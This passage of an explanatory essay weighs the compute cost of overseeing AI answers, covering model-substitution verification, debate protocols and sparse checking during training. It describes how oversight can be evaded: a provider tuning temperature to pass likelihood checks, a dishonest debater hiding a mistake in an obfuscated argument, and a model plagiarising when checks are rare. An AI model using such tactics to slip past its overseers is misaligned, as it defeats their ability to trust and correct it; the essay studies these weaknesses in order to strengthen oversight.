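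This again saves time but not arithmetic. Each pass evaluates five positions to produce 3.36 tokens on average, so the large model does about 49% more arithmetic than if it had written the text alone. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times on a translation and summarisation model with 11 billion parameters. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, at an acceptance rate of 80%, a provider's throughput at a fixed cost per token would rise by 66% for Llama 3 70B and double for Llama 3.1 405B.

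These gains are relative to having the large model write the text. We measured the overhead *C*/*m* relative to running the small model, and by that measure the check takes a lot of compute. Leviathan and colleagues usually got the best results from a draft model about a hundred times smaller than the large one. At that ratio, evaluating five positions with the large model takes about 125 times as much arithmetic as drafting four tokens with the small one.

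The check also compares exact tokens, so it rejects many reasoning passages that make the same point in other words. *ConfSpec* (2026) describes this as a limit on the speed-up and compares whole reasoning steps by meaning instead. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), SpecReason has the large model score each drafted step from 1 to 10, but models acting as judges can be biased and unreliable. Because these scores measure quality, a step can pass even if the large model would never have taken it, so the guarantee about the final text no longer holds.

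### Replaying a text to find out which model wrote it

Scoring can also help check which model a company is running for its customers. A customer who pays for a large model may be getting a smaller one, or a version with its weights rounded off to save money. To find out, a verifier with a trusted copy of the large model can replay the text, which means feeding it through that copy in a single pass.

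Karvonen and colleagues remove most of the uncertainty by having the provider and the verifier share a seed. The model gives each possible token a score, the software adds a random number generated from the seed to each score, and the token with the highest total is chosen. The verifier repeats this calculation and checks whether it gets the provider's token. More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was running the right model. If a token doesn't match, the verifier measures how far the provider's token was below the highest total, since rounding errors usually cause only small gaps. The average gap over 300 tokens was enough to detect a model whose weights had been cut to four bits each.

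Without the seed, the verifier can only check how likely the text is under the genuine model. Karvonen and colleagues found that this takes five to ten times as many samples as checking with the seed for some faults, and that a cheat can evade it. They ran models at reduced precision and adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, until the average likelihood of the text matched that of the genuine model. Detection by likelihood fell almost to chance, while the method with a shared seed kept working. An overseer who accepts any answer with a typical likelihood can be fooled in the same way, because very different texts can have the same average likelihood.

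Ong and colleagues check the model's internal calculations instead. While the model writes, the provider saves a compressed record of the largest values in the model's last layer, which takes 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token. The verifier then compares these with the values from its own run of the model. Validation took 81 milliseconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The method caught every changed model and prompt in their tests, but a provider can still pass by writing the text with a small model and running the large model over it once to produce the record. This matters for reproduction checks because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, such a record shows only that the large model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

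Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *VeriLLM* that verifying text by replay takes about 1% of the resources needed to generate it. But their timings for a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply show 33 milliseconds for the verifiers' pass and 1,278 for generation, or 2.6%. The 33 milliseconds is elapsed time with several verifiers working in parallel, and together they still have to do the arithmetic for every token.

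Cryptographic proofs can spare the verifier from running the model, but most are much slower to produce. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) took 1,259 seconds to prove parts of a 70-billion-parameter model's calculation, with a context of at most eight tokens, and 46 seconds to verify the proof. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a scheme that added about 1% to the provider's work on a ten-second run and took the verifier 12 milliseconds. When the weights are secret, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking obscure factual questions and looking for its characteristic mistakes. This costs about $0.67 per audit for GPT-6 Astra.

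The verifier also doesn't have to replay every record. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that the chance of catching a provider who falsifies a given share of records depends on how many records the verifier samples, not on how many there are. If 1% are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Sampling works better for a customer looking for a pattern of cheating than for an overseer who needs to know whether one answer is sound.

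Replay takes little work because the run has already happened and the verifier has its full output. In a reproduction check, the verifier has no run of Amp(M) to replay, because M wrote the answer.

### Hidden reasoning

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. The same answer can follow from many different chains, or traces, so its probability is a sum over all of them. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) writes this, with *z* for a trace, as

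P(*y* | *x*) = the sum over every *z* of P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Nobody can add this up directly. If a model can choose among 100,000 tokens at each step, the number of possible traces of 10,000 tokens is 1 followed by 50,000 zeros.

Suppose a system takes one line of reasoning in 60% of runs and then gives the answer *y* with probability 0.95. In the other 40%, it takes a different line and gives *y* with probability 0.05. Overall, it gives *y* with probability 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59, which is the number the overseer wants. Scoring *y* after a single reasoning trace gives either 0.95 or 0.05 instead. Scoring *y* without any reasoning gives the probability that the system would answer *y* immediately, which could be higher or lower than all three of these numbers.

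Scoring M's answer after M's own reasoning takes only one quick pass, since both are already written, but a high score doesn't show that the checker would have reasoned the same way. It shows only that the answer follows from the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so there are 1,010 primes below 8,051", almost any model will give "1,010" a high probability as the next thing to write.

The overseer can estimate the sum by having the checker produce its own traces, scoring *y* after each one, and averaging the scores. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that scoring an answer after a given trace takes one pass and, on average, gives the same result as sampling an answer and counting exact matches. If a system writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and 100 tokens of answer, running it again takes 10,100 sequential steps. Scoring *y* after a fresh trace takes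 10,000 steps and then one pass, which saves less than 1%.

Scoring still helps with wording. If every trace reaches the same conclusion but there are 38,000 equally likely ways to phrase it, one trace is enough to measure the probability of M's phrasing, whereas waiting for an exact match would take about 38,000 full runs. Scoring helps much less when the reasoning varies. If only one trace in a thousand leads to M's plan, the first few hundred scores will probably all be close to zero, so the overseer can't tell a rare plan from one the system would never propose.

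Methods for training reasoning models involve the same sum over reasoning traces, and some of them use the answer to look for suitable traces. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) trains a second model to propose reasoning that is likely to lead to the right answer, and derives a lower bound on the answer's probability that gets tighter with more traces. An overseer could use such a bound to show that Amp(M) is reasonably likely to give an answer. A low bound wouldn't justify rejecting the answer, because the true probability might be much higher.

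*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) applies speculative decoding to this situation. A model drafts its answer partway through its reasoning, keeps reasoning, and then checks the draft against what it would write at the end. This saves time writing the answer, but the model still has to finish reasoning before it can check the draft. If it drafts too early, its reasoning may not have settled, and the draft can differ from the final answer.

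An amplified system's final answer also depends on which subquestions H asked, what each copy of M replied, and how H combined the replies. Even if H is a program, the overseer can read off only the probability of the final text given the replies in one particular run. In Ought's small system, for instance, the probability of an answer about creatine that mentions kidney problems would depend heavily on whether that run had asked about side effects. If H is a person, the overseer can't read off any probability for the last step.

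## What does the check cost when the work is split among many subquestions?

An amplified system can split its subquestions into smaller ones. Its work then forms a tree, with the original question at the top and questions simple enough to answer directly at the bottom. Recomputing an answer can require working through the whole tree. A check that visits only part of the tree takes less work, but the overseer has to decide which part to visit and whose answers to trust for the rest.

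### Trusting the model on the subquestions

Suppose every question splits into *b* subquestions and the splitting goes *d* levels deep. The number of questions in the tree, or nodes, is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ = (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(*b* − 1).

With *b* = 3 and *d* = 5, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 nodes. If each node takes about as much work as one call to M, recomputing the whole tree takes about 364 times as much work as M's original answer.

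The earlier question of how many primes lie below 8,051 fits a tree of this size. H can split the range at 3,000 and 6,000, then keep dividing each part into three. Five rounds in all produce 243 runs of about 25 to 37 numbers, each short enough for a person to count its primes by hand. The other 121 nodes only add three counts together.

H can avoid most of this work by asking M for the three counts at the first split, adding them up and comparing the total with M's original answer. The check then visits four nodes instead of 364. The amplified systems in the 2018 experiments also split each question only once.

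All of that saving comes from trusting M on the subquestions, and H gets it with or without seeing M's answer. Seeing the answer helps in another way, because H can ask what it implies about each part:

```
ONE-LEVEL CHECK OF ANSWER A TO QUESTION Q
    H splits Q into subquestions Q1, Q2 and Q3
    ask M: "If A is right, what are the answers to Q1, Q2 and Q3?"
    if those answers don't combine to give A, reject A
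    ask fresh copies of M the subquestions, without showing them A
    if any reply differs from the answer that A implies, reject A
    otherwise accept A
```

Suppose M answered 1,010, which is one too few. When H asks for the breakdown, M gives 430 primes below 3,000, 353 between 3,000 and 6,000, and 227 above 6,000. These add up to 1,010, so H asks fresh copies of M for the three counts and gets 430, 353 and 228. H now knows that the answer is doubtful and that the problem lies above 6,000. H next splits that part in the same way and leaves the other two alone.

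Asking for the breakdown takes one more call to M than asking only for the three counts, so at this level the reproduction check takes slightly more work than recomputation. The extra call is useful only if the answer is wrong, and H could delay it until the totals disagree.

Some answers to a question imply very little about its subquestions. "At least one clause in this contract is unfair" doesn't identify which one, whereas "every clause is fair" implies an answer for each clause.

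### How far the trust extends

The argument for trusting M on the subquestions is inductive and follows the order in which amplification trains M. If M answers the questions at the bottom of the tree correctly, H can combine those answers into correct answers one level up, M can learn those, and so on up to the top.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger turns this into a proof about computer programs. To find out what a program will output, H works out its next step and asks M what the program will output from there. If the program has already finished, H reads off the result. M is therefore right about programs with no steps left, then about programs with one step left, and so on. The proof assumes that training has made M optimal, so that M answers every question exactly as H would with M's help.

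Real models fall short of that. If M gets 1% of subquestions wrong and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among three subanswers is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. When H is adding up primes, any error makes the total wrong unless another cancels it. If M then learned to copy those totals perfectly, about 9% of the answers on the next level would contain an error. The figure would be 91% five levels above the short runs, where the answer depends on 243 short counts. Recomputing the whole tree doesn't solve this if the short counts themselves have a 1% error rate, because the total still depends on all 243 of them.

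Redundancy does help. If H uses three subquestions to ask for the same fact in different ways and takes the majority answer, at least two replies must be wrong to mislead H, which happens about 0.03% of the time. That figure also assumes independent errors, so it doesn't cover a consistent mistake such as the wrong shuffle in the earlier example.

### Finding one false step

Suppose M has written out all 364 answers and they contain exactly one false step. It could be a miscounted short run, or a sum that doesn't follow from the three counts below it. A miscounted run makes every total above it wrong, but the additions are still correct, so checking them won't reveal the miscount.

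If the overseer checks *k* different nodes at random, the chance of finding the false step is *k*/364. A 50% chance takes 182 checks, and a 95% chance takes 346, almost as many as checking every node. Random searches worked well on the sorted list because the overseer only needed to detect a list with many misplaced entries.

Someone who knows where the mistake is can lead the overseer to it much faster. At the top of the tree, this helper says that the count of primes above 6,000 is wrong, then names one of the three parts of that range, and continues down to a single short run. The overseer follows one path of six nodes, checking five additions and then counting the primes in one run.

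In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second model acts as the helper. One model, Alice, defends an answer, and another, Bob, tries to show that it is wrong. A person judges who won, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value, Alice traces through it, and Bob challenges a single call to a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that a different version is installed. The judge can settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

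Paul Christiano has compared debate with a version of approval-based amplification in which M proposes two answers and H asks M subquestions to decide which one earns the reward. M's replies to the subquestions earn rewards in the same way, for being good answers in their own right, whereas debaters give whatever subanswers support their side. Christiano thinks the main advantage of debate is how it chooses subquestions. Amplification may never reach a mistake deep in the tree of subquestions, but debate rewards a model for steering the argument towards it.

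### What debate costs the judge and the debaters

Early theoretical results on debate describe which problems it can settle, but not how much work the debaters must do. If the judge works in polynomial time and the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

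Hubinger compared other schemes in the same way. He assumed that H can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time but nothing harder, and that M is optimal and as powerful as needed. He first showed that imitative and approval-based amplification reach PSPACE, and later raised this to EXP, the problems that take at most exponential time. Debate reaches the larger class NEXP if the judge can question separate copies of each debater, a procedure called cross-examination. If answers can contain pointers to text too long for H to read, imitative amplification can reach every problem that a computer can solve.

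These results concern what an optimal model would answer and don't limit the work needed to train or run one. Hubinger also notes that H may be unable to verify the model's answers. In the discussion under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one commenter argues that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time). If so, arguments about optimal models don't establish that the models people train are safe. Another commenter objects that polynomial time is a poor description of human ability, since a person can solve a small instance of an NP-complete problem but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

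Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, put limits on the work of both the judge and the honest debater. They consider a computation of T steps, some of which call for a human judgement. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Their theorem gives three costs:

- The honest debater does work proportional to at most T log T, which is not much more than the T steps needed to solve the problem without a debate.
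- The judge's work grows only with log T and the length of one question to a human.
- The number of human judgements is a constant that doesn't grow with T.

The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In the prime-counting tree, Alice would write out 364 answers and Bob would name one of them as wrong. The judge would look at that answer and, unless it was a short count, the three below it. But to find the mistake, Bob may have to work through the whole tree himself, unless he already has the right counts. Although the judge reads little, the two debaters together could then use about 700 times as much computation as M's original answer, roughly twice as much as working through the tree once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend people to judge only during training. Afterwards the models still debate, and the overseer trusts Alice's answer unless Bob reports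 a flaw.

The same paper also covers questions on which people disagree. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, Alice might estimate a 3/4 chance that a person would call one study badly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with Alice's estimate. This works only if small changes in the probabilities of individual judgements change the final answer by at most K times as much. An average over many people meets this condition with a small K, but checking whether an odd number of people said "yes" does not, because one changed reply reverses the answer.

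The number of human judgements then grows with K² and still doesn't depend on T, but it can be enormous. With the constants printed in the protocol, settling one objection takes about 20 million judgements even when K is 1. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical version of the protocol might need far fewer judgements.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. It represents the computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's location, output and two inputs, which takes log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. This is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and about 43 for one with a trillion.

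The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every input bit, but under the circuit formula, larger computations can need more. The count also excludes the debaters' work, and the theorems assume the debaters have unlimited power.

### Why the judge needs an opponent

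In ordinary complexity theory, the theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a polynomial-time judge can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single prover, even a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The proof rewrites the computation as a polynomial and evaluates it at randomly chosen points, most of which don't correspond to any real input. A false claim almost always fails at one of those points.

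This method requires an exact description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. The overseer can ask a lawyer whether a clause is fair, but can't evaluate the lawyer's judgement at a point halfway between two clauses. Human judgement is therefore a black box, and the 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult one.

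Suppose a model claims that a lawyer would find every clause of a million-clause contract fair. If one clause is unfair, only a question about that clause will reveal it, and a dishonest model won't bring it up. A judge who questions only this model has to pick clauses to ask about at random. An opponent that has found the unfair clause can point to it, and the lawyer then has to read only that one.

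*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives two cases in which a single prover is enough despite the black box. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements change. An overseer can often make a task more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. In the second, the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, which restores the algebra that the classical proof needs. The contract fits neither case as it stands, because a single unfair clause changes the answer.

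### Mistakes that neither debater can find

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out her whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any step. If she expanded it only where Bob challenged it, the argument could be much shorter, but she could hide mistakes in it (the obfuscated arguments problem).

Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She splits the numbers below it into a few ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can use a quick test similar to Fermat's to show that the number isn't prime. But to win the debate he has to say which range contains a factor, and no known method can find one in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range that has none, and Alice will win.

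Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this with prover-estimator debate, in which Bob's new task is to estimate the probability that each part of Alice's argument is true. Alice picks a part where she thinks his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. A human settles the question at the bottom of the tree. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's probability was, and she gains only if she correctly said whether it was too high or too low.

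Suppose Alice splits a claim into three parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a one in three chance of being false. If Alice hides the mistake in the same way at every level, the chance Bob gives each part falls to one in nine after the second split and one in 243 after the fifth. Alice can't point to a large error in Bob's estimates, so she gains little by hiding the mistake.

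Alice can lose with a correct argument if the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the argument's parts. The protocol can't distinguish a correct argument of this kind from an incorrect one, so it rejects both. The proof's bound on the work Bob needs to do contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected the original theorem's definition of sensitivity.

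*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent condition but has Bob pick parts at random. Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 papers support a claim, and cites 66 that do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of picking one she is wrong about. If Alice cites only 50 papers, being wrong about one could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it may be only one in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob reject her argument as too sensitive, even if all 50 papers do support the claim.

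Let 1/ρ be the smallest chance of picking a false part that the protocol allows at any level. After *d* levels, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 parts per split, five levels and ρ = 4, the tree has about 9.5 billion bottom nodes, but Bob needs to follow only a little over 3,000 random paths to have a 95% chance of catching Alice.

The prime-counting tree allows no such reduction. Any wrong part can change the total, so ρ is 3 and ρᵈ is 243, the number of short runs at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that this number can't be reduced much if the only way to learn about the bottom nodes is to ask a person about each one. A checker that is right 95% of the time would have to ask about at least 219 of the 243. That minimum includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's. To do better, Bob needs some other way of locating the mistake, such as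 knowledge of how the person decides.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Most of these guarantees also rely on the judge deciding the last step correctly. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, criticises debate for requiring correct, unbiased human judgements. Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model could make the judgements less reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both kinds of judge in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries and found the difference stated in its title.

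Wrong verdicts can do more damage when models learn from them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who must learn the judge's standards from the verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, the best learner makes only about *k* extra mistakes, plus a smaller term, if *k* of those answers are false. For debate, they construct problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least some fixed multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes when *k* verdicts are wrong. A model trained on a judge's verdicts can therefore have a much higher error rate than the judge.

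## What does the check cost, and teach, during training?

An overseer can use a check to train M as well as to vet its answers. Recomputation produces a second answer, which M can learn to imitate. A reproduction check produces only a yes or a no, but that can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model becomes more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward.

```
TRAINING ON RECOMPUTED ANSWERS
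    B = Amp(M) answers: Q
    change M's weights to make B a more likely answer to Q

TRAINING ON REPRODUCTION CHECKS
    A = M answers: Q
    r = 1 if Amp(M) says it would have answered A, otherwise 0
    change M's weights to make A more likely, in proportion to r
```

### Imitating answers and earning rewards

Training on reproduction checks in this way is a simple form of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. When a check fails, *r* is 0 and M's weights do not change. Trainers usually subtract a baseline from *r*, such as the average reward so far, so that a failed answer becomes slightly less likely.

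In his 2019 post, William_S (William Saunders) compares REINFORCE with a procedure he calls imitation. In imitation, M proposes an answer, the trainers draw several others from the set of possible answers, Amp(M) rates them all, and M learns to give the highest-rated one. With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both methods train M to give the answer Amp(M) rates highest. In practice, he thinks M could learn faster with imitation if it starts from good human examples, because it doesn't need to explore, and faster with REINFORCE if the examples are poor or M can't reproduce them exactly.

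Rohin Shah and Wei Dai objected that this procedure isn't really imitation. Shah called it a mixture of random search and reinforcement learning, since it still optimises a rating. Imitation would mean ordinary distillation on Amp(M)'s own answers.

Shah also asked why anyone would need reinforcement learning here. Its usual difficulty is working out which of many decisions led to a reward, but M gives one answer and gets one rating. Paul Christiano replied that he normally imagines using reinforcement learning for the distillation step, and that M still has to write its answer one word at a time. Shah suggested treating each word as a separate action. Every action except the last would then get zero reward, and the last would get the rating for the whole answer.

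William_S was puzzled about how this could improve the ratings themselves. His solution was that Amp(M) asks M subquestions while rating an answer, such as what would be most useful to know about an action's consequences. M can earn rewards for its answers to those too, and better subanswers lead to better ratings.

Rewards can also teach M things that imitation can't. Christiano gives the example of a person who stacks blocks quickly and builds a tower that stays up 99% of the time. If M is clumsier, its quick towers may always fall. M should stack slowly, but it can't learn this by imitating a person who never does. A reward for towers that stay up would teach M to slow down, but a reproduction check would not, because the person wouldn't have stacked slowly.

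### How much each signal teaches

A yes or a no carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is easy to predict. Suppose a question has one right answer, Amp(M) always finds it, and M gives it with probability *p*. A check on one of M's answers then provides on average

*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits.

The recomputed answer provides log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is more when M was less likely to give that answer.

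| Chance that M is right | Bits from one check | Bits from one recomputed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 20 |

REINFORCE has the same weakness. On average, its update towards the right answer is only *p* times as large as one that imitates that answer, because M gets no reward unless it happens to produce the answer itself.

The better choice also depends on how much computation each signal takes. Suppose recomputing an answer takes 1,000 times as much computation as running M, and checking one takes 100 times as much. The overseer can then run ten checks with the computation needed to recompute one answer. By the formulas above, ten checks provide more information than one recomputed answer once M is right more than about 7% of the time. So the overseer might recompute answers early in training and switch to checks later. Bits are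 only a rough guide, though, because they don't measure how much a model improves.

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, suggests how much a richer training signal can help. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy wrote its own solutions, and the teacher scored every token in a single pass. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. It used 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it could learn from shorter texts and smaller batches.

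This method needs a probability for each token, so it won't work if a person writes Amp(M)'s final answer. The scores can also fail to penalise the mistake that matters most to the overseer. In one example, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalised the words that led to the faulty reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the reasoning.

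### When almost no answers pass

If Amp(M) would accept only one in a million of M's early answers, the overseer needs a million checks on average to find one to reward. At 100 units each, that is 100 million units of work, compared with 1,000 to recompute the answer. Christiano gives the example of training a model to write emails. Nearly every possible string of characters is nonsense, so rewarding only good emails gives the model almost nothing to learn from.

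One remedy is partial credit. If the question is how many primes are below 8,051, the overseer could reward answers according to how close they are to a quick estimate. Dividing 8,051 by its natural logarithm gives about 895, so an answer of 1,000 would earn more than an answer of 5,000. But 895 would earn more than the correct answer, 1,011. Christiano recommends treating such rewards as hints that M can rely on early in training, while the trainers gradually shift the weight to the real reward.

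Demonstrations are another kind of hint. The overseer can recompute some answers, train M to imitate them, and start using checks once M passes a reasonable share of them. If M passes 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of containing at least one pass. The Thinking Machines researchers began their main maths experiment by training a small model to imitate solutions to 400,000 problems. The model then scored 60% on the AIME, an American maths competition, and training it on scores for its own solutions raised this to 70%. Christiano also expects to start from a model trained by imitation, even when the rest of the training is reinforcement learning.

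### Using one recomputed answer many times

Trainers now often sample several answers to each question. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for maths problems, in which the model writes several candidate solutions and a program gives a reward of 1 to each one whose final answer matches a single reference answer. If the reference answer comes from recomputation, the overseer computes it only once however many candidates there are, whereas a reproduction check has to examine the candidates themselves.

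For *n* candidates, recomputation costs *R* + *nE* and separate checks cost *nC*. Recomputation is therefore cheaper when

*n* > *R*/(*C* − *E*),

provided that comparing two answers costs less than checking one. With *R* at 1,000, *C* at 100 and *E* close to zero, the two methods cost the same for 10 candidates. For 16 candidates, recomputation costs 1,000 and the checks cost 1,600. If a comparison costs 50, as it might for prose, recomputation becomes cheaper only above 20 candidates.

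An overseer can skip some of those checks. If the 16 candidates contain only five different answers, five checks are enough, which reduces the total from 1,600 to 500. If the question has only one right answer, the overseer can stop as soon as an answer passes and compare the other candidates with it. Checking the most common answer first might then reduce the total to 100. The full 1,600 is necessary when the candidates are all different and none passes, or when a question has many good answers, so that the overseer learns little about the others from one that passes. A single recomputed answer isn't much use for questions with many good answers either, since most good candidates won't match it.

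Recomputation has another advantage when every candidate is wrong. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular training method, scores each candidate by subtracting the group's average reward from the candidate's own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 candidates pass, each of those scores about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If none pass, they all score zero and M learns nothing, even though the overseer has done the checks. An overseer who recomputed the answer still has an answer for M to imitate.

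M can usefully practise on the same question only a limited number of times. Thinking Machines reports that repeating questions in reinforcement learning often leads a model, especially a large one, to memorise the final answers. A recomputed answer also goes out of date as M and therefore Amp(M) improve.

### Checking only some of the answers

The overseer can also save work by checking only a fraction *f* of M's answers, which reduces the overhead from *C*/*m* to *f* × *C*/*m*. Under Christiano's condition, an overseer that does ten times as much work per answer as M must judge less than a tenth of M's answers. Judging exactly a tenth would double the total work, and judging one in 100 would add 10%. If a check takes 100 times as much work as an answer from M and recomputation takes 1,000 times as much, the same 10% allows one check in every 1,000 answers or one recomputation in every 10,000.

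In 2017, Christiano sketched a budget he would be happy with. Making training safer could slow learning by 10%, and calling an overseer 1,000 times as expensive as the model once every 10,000 runs would add another 10%. If he trained a series of increasingly capable models, and each took only a fifth as long to train as the next, the earlier ones would together add 25% to the cost of the last, though without that ratio the series could cost much more. He has also argued that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

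M then has to learn from a few answers with rewards and many without, which is called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. A common approach is to train a model that takes little compute to run to predict the overseer's verdicts, and use its predictions as rewards for the unchecked answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips covering less than 1% of the programs' behaviour.

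Later work on language models uses similar stand-ins. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small classifier on a few labelled examples and uses it to choose which of a model's reasoning traces to train on. This achieved accuracy comparable to that from training with 10 to 15 times as much labelled data. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) uses a judge model's score for a single token as a graded reward. With a strong judge, this worked about as well as rewards based on known answers, and combining the two improved results by 5 to 10 percentage points on several reasoning tasks.

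M itself is the stand-in that takes the least compute. The trainers can sample a group of answers and treat the most common one as correct. This works until M becomes confident in a wrong answer, because training then rewards that answer and makes it more common. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that models trained this way improved at first and then quickly got worse. Performance stayed stable when the researchers removed the questions on which the majority answer was wrong.

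A few true answers can prevent much of this damage. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 maths problems with known answers and 3,000 without. It averaged 42.6% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for the best method that used 45,000 problems and no known answers. With 4,000 problems with known answers and 12,000 without, it did better than a model trained on 45,000 with known answers. Simply mixing the two kinds of problem scored only 0.6 points higher than training on the 1,000 with known answers alone. The larger gains came from tracking how often the model agreed with its own majority answer, and using only those problems without known answers where this rate changed during training in the same way as on the problems with them.

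The overseer can also choose which true answers to obtain. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* recommends spending human attention on the cases likely to be most informative, instead of on a random sample. Wang and colleagues measure how informative a case is by how much the true answer would change the scores in a group. Suppose six of eight candidates give the same wrong answer and the other two are right. With the majority answer as the reference, the wrong candidates score +0.58 and the right ones −1.73. With the true answer as the reference, they score −0.58 and +1.73, so the true answer is well worth obtaining. If all eight candidates gave the same wrong answer, they would score zero with either reference, and the true answer wouldn't change anything unless M imitated it.

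The overseer can't calculate this before obtaining the true answer, so Wang and colleagues train small classifiers to predict it from signals such as the spread of M's answers and their lengths. Their method uses the majority answer where it looks reliable, obtains true answers where they would help most, and discards the remaining questions. With true answers to 20% of the questions, it closed much of the gap with training on true answers for every question.

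Dai asked whether semi-supervised reinforcement learning could compete with ordinary reinforcement learning. A model trained on a simple reward, such as the score in a game, might learn an accurate internal copy of that reward and use it to compare many possible actions. If the reward comes from an overseer that does ten times as much computation as the model, the model can learn only a rough copy. Even that would use much of its capacity, leaving less for finding good actions to compare. Another reader worried that a few verdicts might not contain enough information to determine what the overseer wants.

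The maths experiments are somewhat reassuring about the amount of information, but they don't address Dai's point about computation. Comparing a final answer with a reference takes almost no computation, so the model in those experiments doesn't have to learn a copy of anything complicated.

Dai also wondered why Christiano wanted to use reinforcement learning when Amp(M) could supply answers to imitate. People usually choose reinforcement learning because they have no demonstrations, because judging answers takes less work than producing them, or because they want the model to do better than its teachers. Dai thought none of these reasons applied to amplification, but the second does whenever *C* is well below *R*, as it is for factoring. Christiano endorsed the reply that finding an answer the overseer accepts may be much easier for M than imitating the overseer directly.

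### Larger penalties for rarer checks

An overseer who checks one answer in 100 will miss most of the bad ones. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes to make up for this with larger penalties. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a less certain punishment has to be more severe.

Suppose a bad answer earns M a reward of *g* when nobody catches it. The overseer catches it with probability *q*, withholds the reward and imposes a penalty of *L*. M's expected reward is (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*, which is below zero when

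*L* > *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

With a gain of 1 and a 1% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 99. If the check misses half of the bad answers it examines, the chance of detection falls to 0.5% and the penalty has to be more than 199.

Saunders's main example is a model that writes essays using a large library and might plagiarise one of the books. The overseer can't read the whole library but can compare each essay with a few books picked at random. If the library has a million books and the overseer reads ten, the chance of finding the source of a plagiarised essay is one in 100,000. If the model gains 1 from plagiarism that isn't caught, the penalty for being caught has to be more than 99,999 for plagiarism to lose reward on average.
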